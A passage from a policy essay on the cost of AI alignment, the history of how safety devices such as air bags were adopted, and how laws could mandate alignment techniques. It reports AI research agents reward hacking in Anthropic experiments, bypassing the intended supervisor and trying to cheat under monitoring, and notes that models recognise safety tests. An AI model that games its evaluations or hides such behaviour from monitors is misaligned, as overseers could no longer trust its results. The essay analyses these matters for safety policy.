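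That share rises if aligned models fall further behind unaligned ones in efficiency with each generation. If the computation for alignment research starts at 11 per cent of the first model's development cost, and that percentage doubles with each generation, it reaches 88 per cent by the fourth generation and 176 per cent by the fifth, far more than the rest of the project. A 10 per cent alignment tax on products would compound more slowly, reaching 61 per cent over five generations (1.1⁵ = 1.61).

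Compounding wouldn't matter if AI systems found a single solution that worked at every level of capability. Leike points out that people would then only need to raise enough money to find it in time. If the research would cost $1 billion without a tax and the world could raise $50 billion, even a 4,000 per cent tax would be affordable. But if alignment research fell behind, developers would still have to slow down together, and the strategy would again depend on agreement.

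Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 tested how well AI can do this research. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one in which a weak model supervised the training of a stronger one, much as people might one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than the weak one and 1 if it performed as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a total cost of about $18,000.

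Their best method also worked on mathematics (a score of 0.94) and, less well, on coding (0.47). It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using the company's production systems. Some of the copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Anthropic caught these cases, but it had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score. Most alignment problems are harder to score, so similar cheating could be harder to catch.

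The second experiment came closer to ordinary practice. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude worked on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. It found fixes for all ten that did no measured damage to the models' abilities. On deception, it closed 85 per cent of the gap between a small model's score and a perfect one. Proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20 per cent on average, but they couldn't test and revise their ideas.

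Anthropic then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. The winning method used just over 2,000 training examples, and Anthropic estimates it was about 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure.

This is strong evidence that research can lower the development tax for faults that researchers already know how to measure. It is much weaker evidence about the peak. Anthropic rejected a method only if it damaged abilities on a fixed list, and didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. A monitoring model also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of them, because the monitored model still tended to reveal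 them in its written reasoning, but future models may not.

### Whether companies would give alignment enough of their AI

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, doubts that companies will use their systems this way. Companies already employ many people capable of alignment research, but most of their researchers work on making models more powerful. He expects them to divide their AI workers similarly. A leading company with a rival a few months behind would still argue that it had to keep advancing, right up to the point where its systems became dangerous.

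A company could answer that it will change its priorities when the danger is real. Dickens would find this easier to believe if companies were more careful now. A better reply, from one reader, is that a constant share of resources might be enough. If a company puts 5 per cent of its resources into alignment, and AI makes all its researchers more productive, the amount of alignment work grows as the problem gets harder. However, a constant share would fall short during a peak in the alignment tax like the one Cotton-Barratt expects.

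Anthropic estimated that safety work took 6 per cent of its AI research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure may understate the effort because, as Anthropic noted, safety research usually needs less computation than training a frontier model. By August, Claude was leading about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to ratings by the company's own models. Anthropic expects such figures to shift if developers coordinate a slowdown, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

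Other measures are rougher. Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Finke counted publications up to 2025 in *How much of AI labs research is safety* and found that safety's share had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. Readers objected that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of publications doesn't measure its share of their work.

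An agreement could change the division of computing power much more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a company that uses 66 per cent of its computing power for capability research when nothing limits its pace and 20 per cent when it has to slow down. The paper proposes that companies log all their computing work so that auditors could check the split.

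Meanwhile, capability research is speeding up. AP (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly in late 2026 as a year earlier. The estimate came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. With the same share of resources, safety research would have kept pace with capability research only if AI had sped it up by a similar amount, and the published figures don't show whether it did.

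### Money, results and delay

In December 2022, Christiano discussed these problems with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Christiano expected AI companies to put between 5 and 50 per cent of their investment into alignment, depending on how serious the risks looked. Alfour expected 1 to 5 per cent. Anthropic's 6 per cent is near the boundary between the two predictions, but it covers only computing power used in one week, at a company more concerned about AI risk than most.

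Alfour's deeper objection was that more funding might not produce results. Funders find it hard to recognise good alignment research, and companies may count public relations spending as safety spending. He also expected techniques that work in the laboratory to fail outside it. For example, a model that can take notes on the internet might store some of its knowledge there, where tools for examining the model's internals would miss it. If he is right, a company could spend heavily on alignment and still face a high tax at the peak.

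Christiano thought researchers could discover many such failures in advance. If a plan depends on understanding a model's internals, they can check whether they understand the internals of models that aren't yet dangerous. They can also give a model a weak supervisor and see whether it behaves well only until it can overpower that supervisor. Alfour replied that companies would dismiss such results as artificial. He also said that automated research would require AI systems to do the alignment work before they became dangerous, and he didn't know how to arrange that.

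Their discussion also suggests how much delay developers might accept under modest pressure. If the risks looked significant but subtle, Christiano expected concern to delay AI development by three to six months. He expected a delay of one to two years in a typical scenario where things were going badly. A technique that added two months would fit within either estimate, but developers would probably need alarming evidence to accept one that added nine months, as the first alignment of GPT-3 did. OpenAI's two-week pause was much shorter, although its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company described the pause.

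### What a lower tax achieves

Cheaper safety may encourage developers to go faster. In Gan's earlier race model, this cancelled 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain. With a peak ahead, a partial technique that works well on today's models could do more harm than that, because developers who felt safe would reach the peak sooner, leaving less time for the research that more money can't speed up.

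Gan's later model suggests that safety research could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe without slowing anyone down. Under the baseline assumptions, a company diverts computing power from its customers early and uses it for safety research, while capability advances on the same dates as before. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. Few people would accept the risk that remains in either case.

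Reducing the tax makes an agreement easier to sustain, even if some tax remains. Take the earlier example of two equal developers competing for a prize worth 100, and suppose skipping the technique carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. If a developer that skips it beats a careful rival nine times out of ten, the expected penalty for skipping must exceed 37.5 before both developers will use the technique whatever the other does. If the tax is so small that the developer that skips the technique wins only 55 times in 100, an expected penalty just above 2.5 is enough. Inspectors who caught only one cheat in ten could then deter cheating with a fine of a little over 25. With the larger tax, the fine would have to exceed 375, almost four times the prize.

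## How known safety devices came into use in other industries

No AI developer has yet had to decide whether to use a known alignment solution, but carmakers and toolmakers in the United States have faced similar decisions about three safety devices that worked: air bags, a table saw that protects its user's fingers, and automatic emergency braking. In each case, competing manufacturers had to pay for the device and regulators tried to require it, so the cases bear on premises 2, 3 and 6.

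### Air bags

The engineer John Hetrick patented an inflating cushion for cars in 1953, but reliable crash sensors did not exist until the late 1960s. General Motors offered air bags as an option costing a few hundred dollars on some of its larger cars in model years 1974 to 1976. It sold only about 10,000 cars with them and then dropped the option.

Carmakers took the weak sales as a sign that customers wouldn't pay for air bags. They also objected to the cost, and worried about lawsuits over bags that failed or went off by accident. From 1969, the government repeatedly proposed, postponed and cancelled a rule on passive restraints, which work without the occupant doing anything. In 1977 it ordered carmakers to start fitting them in the 1982 model year, and estimated that they could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

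The order allowed automatic seat belts as well as air bags. Carmakers planned to use these cheaper belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, and most designs let passengers detach them. In 1981, under President Reagan, the regulator decided that too many people would detach the belts and cancelled the whole requirement. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the regulator should have considered requiring air bags alone.

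A 1984 rule required carmakers to phase in passive restraints from the 1987 model year unless enough states passed seat belt laws. By 1990, Chrysler had made driver's air bags standard in all its American-built cars and was advertising them. Congress then required air bags in all new cars from the 1998 model year, 24 years after General Motors first sold them to the public. The regulator estimates that air bags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017.

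### A saw that spares fingers

Stephen Gass developed SawStop, a safety device for table saws, in 1999. The blade carries an electrical signal that changes when skin touches the blade, triggering a brake. The blade stops and its momentum pulls it below the table, so the user usually gets a shallow cut instead of losing a finger. Day on Torts' *Verdict Affirmed in Table Saw Injury Case* notes that Gass showed the device to several major manufacturers, including Ryobi in 2000. They declined to license it, so he and his partners started making saws themselves.

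In 2003 the partners asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require such protection on every table saw. They stood to profit from the rule, but the case for it was strong. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that doctors treated about 49,000 blade injuries in 2017, including roughly 4,500 amputations. It puts the cost of those injuries at $3.97 billion, more than two thirds of it for pain and suffering.

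In 2012, the device added about $58 to SawStop's cost of making a saw. Redesigning other companies' saws would cost more, and CPSC expected the device to add $193 to $651 to the price of a bench saw, the light, portable type that makes up most sales. The cheapest bench saws sold for about $130. Even so, CPSC calculated that the device would prevent $3,153 of harm over a bench saw's life, at a total cost of $338 to $1,210.

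Toolmakers objected that the rule would price out hobbyists and small businesses and give SawStop a monopoly. They preferred a better blade guard, which the industry's voluntary standard has required since 2010. But CPSC found no fall in injuries between 2010 and 2021. Users often take guards off to see the blade or make certain cuts. In the toolmakers' own sample of accidents, more than half of the injured users whose saws came with the new guard had removed it. Proposals to add a device like SawStop's to the voluntary standard failed in 2015 and 2016.

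Patents were another obstacle. Bosch developed a saw that pulled its blade away without destroying it. SawStop, whose inventor wanted every saw to have such a device, complained that Bosch's saw infringed its patents, and in January 2017 a federal trade body barred Bosch from importing or selling the saw in the United States.

Injured users also sued manufacturers for leaving the device out. A jury awarded Carlos Osorio $1.5 million against Ryobi, and an appeals court upheld the verdict (Judge Torruella, 2011). The toolmakers' trade group estimated that redesigning a company's saws would cost $2 million to $10 million, so two to seven such verdicts would have cost a company at least as much. But plaintiffs could not be sure of winning. Ryobi won a similar case in 2012, according to *SawStop Table Saw Litigation* (Wheeler, 2014), although an appeals court later reversed that result.

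CPSC formally proposed a rule in 2017, revised the proposal in 2023 and withdrew it on 29 September 2025. Any new attempt would have to start with a new proposal (Federal Register, 2025). No federal rule requires the device in 2026, 27 years after Gass developed it.

CPSC says the rule would have mandated a single patented technology and given a monopoly to a foreign company, as SawStop by then had a German owner. But the proposal required only that a saw limit the depth of a cut, by any method. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* adds that some of SawStop's patents had expired, that other companies had found ways around them, and that SawStop had offered to share a remaining key patent if the rule passed. The fear of a monopoly was reasonable in 2003 but had much less basis by 2025.

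### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Research on it began in the 1990s, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, began testing such systems in 2010. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 per cent of the American market promised to make it standard.

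NHTSA brokered the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The carmakers agreed to put automatic braking in at least 95 per cent of their lighter vehicles by 2023, and of all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. About 90 per cent of the light vehicles they made in 2022 already had it. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December that all 20 carmakers had met the final target.

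The pledge set a low standard. A system could qualify by slowing a car by 10 miles an hour in either of two tests, one at 12 miles an hour and the other at 25. Slowing from 25 to 15 removes 64 per cent of a car's kinetic energy, but slowing from 60 to 50 removes only 31 per cent. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* reports that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur in crashes above 25 miles an hour. Many carmakers have since installed systems that perform much better than the pledge required.

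In 2024, on orders from Congress, NHTSA issued a rule that requires cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA estimated that each year the rule would save at least 362 lives, prevent 24,321 injuries and cost $354 million. Fortune (2024) gives the cost as $82 a vehicle, which seems too high for an average, since $354 million spread over the roughly 15 million new light vehicles Americans buy each year is about $24 each.

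The carmakers' trade association challenged this stricter rule in court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 because 2025 models still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). A safety group quoted in Perez's (2026) *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

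### What made adoption quick or slow

| Device | Early evidence | General use in new products | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air bags | On sale in 1974 | 1998 model year | 24 |
| Finger-saving saws | On sale in 2004 | Not reached by 2026 | More than 22 |
| Basic automatic braking | Federal tests in 2010 | About 90 per cent in 2022 | 12 |

Cost explains part of the difference. The stricter braking rule would add perhaps 0.1 per cent to the price of a typical car, whereas the saw device would more than double the price of the cheapest saws, even at the lower estimate. But large cabinet saws sell for $1,399 to $5,000, and CPSC estimated that the device would prevent about $11,600 of harm over the life of each one, at a cost of $576 to $1,276. Most manufacturers still left the device off these saws, so they must have had reasons other than cost.

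One of those reasons was probably legal. If a manufacturer fits a safety device to one model, people injured by its other models can more easily argue that those should have had it too. The risk of lawsuits can therefore discourage companies from adopting a device gradually, even though they can also be sued for not adopting it at all. This problem is smaller when all the manufacturers adopt a device together, as the carmakers did in 2016.

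Insurers clearly helped bring safety devices into cars. They pay for crashes, so they had reason to sue the government over air bags and to fund the institute that tested automatic brakes. But much of the harm from saws is pain and suffering, which health insurance doesn't cover. Visible victims evidently weren't enough to persuade most toolmakers to act, even with thousands of amputations a year.

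Regulation helped most when manufacturers believed it was coming. Carmakers promised to install automatic brakes while NHTSA was already testing and rating them. The decision on the saw petition took 22 years, and toolmakers that did nothing in that time avoided the expense.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Some of the obstacles would be smaller for a known alignment solution. Every developer would have access to the method by definition, so a patent dispute like SawStop's is less likely. Table saws last 10 to 24 years, and a manufacturer may face claims over old ones for most of that time, but AI companies replace their models within months. NHTSA gave carmakers five years to meet its braking rule, partly to fit their redesign schedules, whereas AI companies could apply a new technique to their next model without waiting for a factory to retool.

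The braking pledge is also encouraging because 20 competing automakers kept it even though breaking it carried no legal penalty. Far fewer companies build the most capable AI models, so a similar pledge might work if a known solution were as cheap as automatic braking and an independent body could test for it.

However, the pledge covered a device that mainly protects the people in the car. NHTSA doubted that braking for pedestrians would spread as quickly without a rule, because it protects people outside the vehicle. Most of the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe would likewise go to people who aren't the developer's customers. The saw case gives even less reason for optimism, because most buyers chose cheaper saws without the device even though the person at risk was usually the buyer or someone who worked with the buyer.

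Evidence that an alignment technique works would also be much harder to collect. With about 30,000 emergency-room injuries a year, CPSC could see that the new blade guards hadn't reduced the total. The evidence still conflicted, because CPSC's study of 2017 injuries found a risk seven times higher on saws without the new guard. Suppose an alignment technique cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent a year to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 60 per cent if the technique didn't work and 90 per cent if it did. A developer would therefore learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe.

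Frequent accidents also let manufacturers correct a device after its release. Early air bags killed more than 290 people, many of them children or small adults who were sitting too close. Investigators traced the deaths to the force of the bags, and carmakers redesigned the bags. Developers could correct an alignment technique in the same way only if its first failures were small. After a catastrophe, there might be no courts where survivors could sue, or no insurers able to pay.

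Car tests are also easier to trust than tests of AI models. Engineers can drive a car at a dummy and measure whether it stops, and the car has no aims of its own that might lead it to behave well only during the test. Volkswagen did program its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, but people at the company chose to cheat, whereas a misaligned AI model might cheat on a test without its developer's knowledge.

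Finally, partial adoption works much better for cars than for AI. If 95 per cent of cars have automatic brakes, the public gets roughly 95 per cent of the benefit. But an AI company that applied an alignment solution to every model except its most capable one might leave most of the danger in place.

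## Requiring a known technique by law

A law can require every developer in a country to use a technique, including those that would not adopt it by choice. Premise 6 is that no law will do this in time. Whether that is true depends on how lawmakers could write such a law, what the laws of 2026 already require, and whether legislatures can keep up with the technology.

### Forms a mandate could take

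Suppose researchers have published a training technique that adds four months to the development of each new model and costs the developer $3 billion in lost sales. It cuts the chance that the model causes a $100 billion disaster from 5 to 1 per cent. A legislature that wanted developers to use the technique could write the requirement in at least five ways.

A *design standard* would require developers to use the known technique. Inspectors could check compliance from training records, without judging whether the finished model was aligned. But a developer that invented something better would break the law by switching to it.

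A *performance standard* would set a result, such as a chance of disaster no higher than 1 per cent, and let developers choose how to achieve it. Regulators often prefer this form for ordinary products, and both the proposed saw rule and the American braking rule used it. But a performance standard needs a reliable test. Nobody can directly measure a 1 per cent chance of disaster, so the rule would have to use a substitute, such as how often a model tries to escape its developer's control in simulations. Models increasingly recognise such simulations, which makes the results less reliable. A design standard may therefore be easier to enforce for alignment, even though it is usually cruder.

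A *best-available-technique duty* becomes stricter as techniques improve. The US Clean Air Act requires large new industrial plants to use the best available pollution controls, which the permitting authority determines after weighing their cost. An AI developer under such a duty would have to use the technique until a better one appeared, then switch to that one. Much would depend on whether the regulator considered four months too great a burden.

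Under a law requiring an *approved safety case*, a developer would have to convince a regulator that a system was acceptably safe before using it. Britain introduced this requirement for offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A developer could offer the known alignment technique as its main evidence or argue for an alternative. Without either, it would have to wait to use the system.

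Under *liability*, a developer that failed to take reasonable care would have to pay for the resulting harm. A court would decide only after the harm whether reasonable care had included using the technique.

### Liability when a whole industry skips a precaution

In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the American east coast met a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Almost no tug company supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable. He reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a new and available device, and that some precautions are so important that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone else omits them.

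On this reasoning, an AI developer that skipped a known solution could not defend itself by pointing out that its rivals had skipped it too. This matters because, if the pessimistic argument is right, many developers would skip the solution.

Hand later gave a rule for deciding which precautions a careful person takes in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss. When a precaution removes only part of the risk, the relevant P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

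The imagined technique reduces the probability of a $100 billion disaster by 4 percentage points, which is worth $4 billion. Its burden is $3 billion, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent. But a court that thought the technique had only a 50 per cent chance of working would value it at $2 billion and find no negligence. The court would need to be more than 75 per cent confident that it worked. If researchers cut the burden to $500 million, that threshold would fall to 12.5 per cent.

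Liability works poorly for large disasters because a company can lose no more than it owns. A developer worth $50 billion would value the same technique at only $2 billion (4 per cent of $50 billion) and would rather risk being sued than adopt it. Lawsuits also usually come after the harm has happened. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but insufficient because the incentives are misaligned. He said so while endorsing Amodei's position that new rules should leave existing liability intact and that complying with them should not protect a company from being sued. Under that arrangement, a developer could meet every regulation and still owe damages for ignoring a technique that a careful company would have used.

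### What the law requires at the end of 2026

No state or European law on advanced AI requires a particular alignment technique. California, New York and Illinois mostly require the largest developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk, publish the document and follow it.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | None required |
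| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 | Much the same, with explicit duties on internal use | Annual independent audit |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks | Outside evaluation, with exceptions, for companies that follow the Code of Practice |

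The wording leaves developers a lot of freedom. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" a list of subjects, including the use of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The list also includes the risk from models used inside the company, including models that get around oversight. The official digest of California's law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), contains the same phrase about best practices.

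A known solution could enter the law through that phrase once most of the industry used it. But one early adopter wouldn't make a consensus, and a developer could probably satisfy the requirement by explaining why it had chosen something else. The laws are better at enforcing promises. If a company wrote in its framework that it would apply a known solution to every model, it would have a legal duty to do so. It could withdraw the promise by publishing a new framework with a justification, though, and a company that never made the promise would have no such duty. The laws therefore make voluntary commitments somewhat enforceable, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

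Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. An auditor would therefore notice if a company had promised a technique and applied only half of it, but could not require a technique that the company had left out of its framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are very small compared with a delay that costs $3 billion.

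Lawmakers have repeatedly removed the parts of these laws that came closest to a mandate. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, is a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency, in the words of a California State Assembly committee analysis. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a ban much like SB 1047's, but later amendments removed it. This history is stronger evidence for premise 6 than the content of any single law.

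The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models there to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. Signatories to its safety chapter must consider loss of control, among other risks, and may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

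The Code lists possible mitigations, such as training a model to refuse certain requests and using methods that keep its written reasoning transparent, and the company chooses which are appropriate. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the arrangement resembles a safety case that the developer approves itself, with a regulator able to object. But the Code expects a company's safety framework to be state of the art, which brings it closer than any of the American state laws to a duty to use the best available technique. If a known solution became the state of the art, the European Commission would have a good argument that companies should use it. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

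### The main bill before Congress

The main federal bill proposing stronger rules in the United States is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July with four co-sponsors. It would require a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. At least every six months, that organisation would report whether the company was keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and recommend corrections. The assessments would cover internal use as well as released models.

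The bill does not name an alignment technique, but it offers three ways for one to become a requirement:

- An official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. The official could perhaps add a known solution to those requirements.
- A verifier could recommend the technique as a correction. The company would have two weeks to describe its response, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate.
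- If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. The order could depend on whether "specified safeguards" were present, so the Secretary could forbid a company to run a model until it had applied the technique.

The third power is the most forceful, but it is only for emergencies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violating an order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Fines for ordinary violations would be up to $1 million a day. At that rate, a company that saved $3 billion by releasing a model four months early would take more than eight years to lose that much in fines. The bill also lets the Attorney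 General ask a court to order compliance, which is probably a more useful threat than the fines.

A bigger problem is that the bill deems a model acceptable if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits but, without the technique, carries the 5 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the model passes. Hand's formula would still require the technique, because it compares the $3 billion burden with the $4 billion of expected harm the technique removes. Verifiers who applied the bill's definition literally could approve very useful models whose developers had skipped a precaution worth taking.

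The bill would also prevent states from imposing new obligations on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft it grew from the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall as written because it would override so many state laws. Replacing state laws with federal rules is worse if the federal rules turn out weak, because states could not then require developers to use a known solution.

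A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is stricter. It would make developers submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy programme for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This is closer to requiring an approved safety case, but it would not cover models that developers keep for their own use.

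### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's principles

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

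Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Both require outside evaluators, but evaluators under Anthropic's draft would certify themselves instead of needing a licence, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

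For a known solution, the most important difference is that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so it could not require the technique, however good the evidence became. The draft would also override state laws, leaving only Congress able to impose the requirement. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

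Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had published in June into legislative text and did not contain everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a circulated bill shows what its author would accept, and that he found those terms unacceptable. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the bill about state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

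In his second pacing essay, the following month, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test models and audit companies.
3. Evaluators must work inside companies with access like an employee's.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people.
5. Companies must pace the frontier, so that safety work can keep up with capabilities.

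He also wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. This differs considerably from the October draft, although it is a statement of principles, which is easier to publish than a bill.

None of the five would require a particular technique, but three would make it easier to require one. The embedded evaluators could check that companies complied, and the limits on speed would make the four months less of a competitive disadvantage, because rivals would be waiting anyway.

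### Objections to a mandate

A law could lock in an inferior method. Suppose it names the imagined technique, which leaves a 1 per cent risk, and a year later someone finds another that leaves 0.25 per cent. Developers who obey the law would then run four times the necessary risk. Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by allowing any method that an evaluator finds at least as safe. The FRONTIER Act's yearly reviews would also help, and the bill would take away a verifier's licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. Anthropic's October draft is more open to this objection than a carefully written design standard or the FRONTIER Act, because no official could update it.

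Officials would also have to judge a technique whose merits experts might still dispute, and the institutions for doing so barely exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June specified how to override state laws much more fully than how to measure risks, set thresholds or choose assessors. As a first step, the FRONTIER Act would allow panels of experts to advise on licensing verifiers.

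But waiting for experts to agree also has a downside. On Hand's figures, an official who is 80 per cent sure that the technique works should require it, because the expected benefit of $3.2 billion exceeds the $3 billion burden. The official should be more cautious if a mistaken mandate would lead companies to drop other precautions, and official approval of a technique could easily have that effect.

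Some critics expect the leading companies to write the rules for their own benefit. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha describes the worry that big laboratories can afford lawyers, auditors and former regulators, while smaller ones mainly bear the costs. SawStop's rivals made a similar complaint about its petition. The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by exempting small companies from the heaviest duties. Its audit requirement starts at $1 billion of AI spending over three years, and its requirement for licensed verifiers starts at $10 billion.

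Exemptions create a different risk, because the Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If dangerous abilities became much cheaper to develop, a small company could have them and still be exempt from verification. A cheap technique would ease this conflict, because lawmakers could require all developers to use it without driving any of them out of business.

The largest companies have their own complaints about access. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a policy director at NetChoice, a tech industry group, who feared that audits and data-sharing would endanger trade secrets. The bill lets developers impose confidentiality rules on verifiers and remove secrets from published reports. Some exposure is still unavoidable, because verifiers can't check a training technique without seeing how a company trains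 its models.

Developers' internal use of their own models was once an obvious gap in the law, and American lawmakers have done quite a lot to close it. California and Illinois require large developers to send officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and the FRONTIER Act would let the government restrict such use. The European Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the market. Under one of its recitals, a company's own model doesn't count as on the market if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A developer could use that exception for a model that only does research, which may be the most dangerous kind.

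A company might also move to another state or country to escape a mandate. Moving to another state hardly helps, because developers sell in all of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar state laws have in effect created a national standard. A country with a large market can also make the technique a condition of selling there. It has much less influence over a foreign company's internal models, and none of these laws would stop a Chinese developer from skipping the technique at home. The objection therefore gives little reason to expect American companies to leave, but it does show that a national law doesn't bind developers everywhere.

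### Whether a law could arrive in time

Legislation is slow compared with AI development. In June 2026, Amodei worried that the first government actions on AI were already at least a year behind the technology. Illinois signed its law in July 2026, and its audits begin 18 months later. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would then have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable licence. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the first assessments might not start until the middle of 2028. Companies replace their models within months, so they could release several generations before the assessments begin.

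Congress has not moved quickly so far. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a separate safety bill. People who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* considered it the only one with a chance before 2027.

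Lawmakers can answer this objection by acting before a solution exists. They can create a regulator with the power to require a technique that is not yet known, license the evaluators and give them access to companies. Once researchers found a solution, the regulator would only have to write a rule. This is a good argument for passing something like the FRONTIER Act early, and against any law that fixes its requirements in advance. The regulator could still be slow, because an agency can also take decades, as the one responsible for table saws did.

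### Why developers might ask for a mandate

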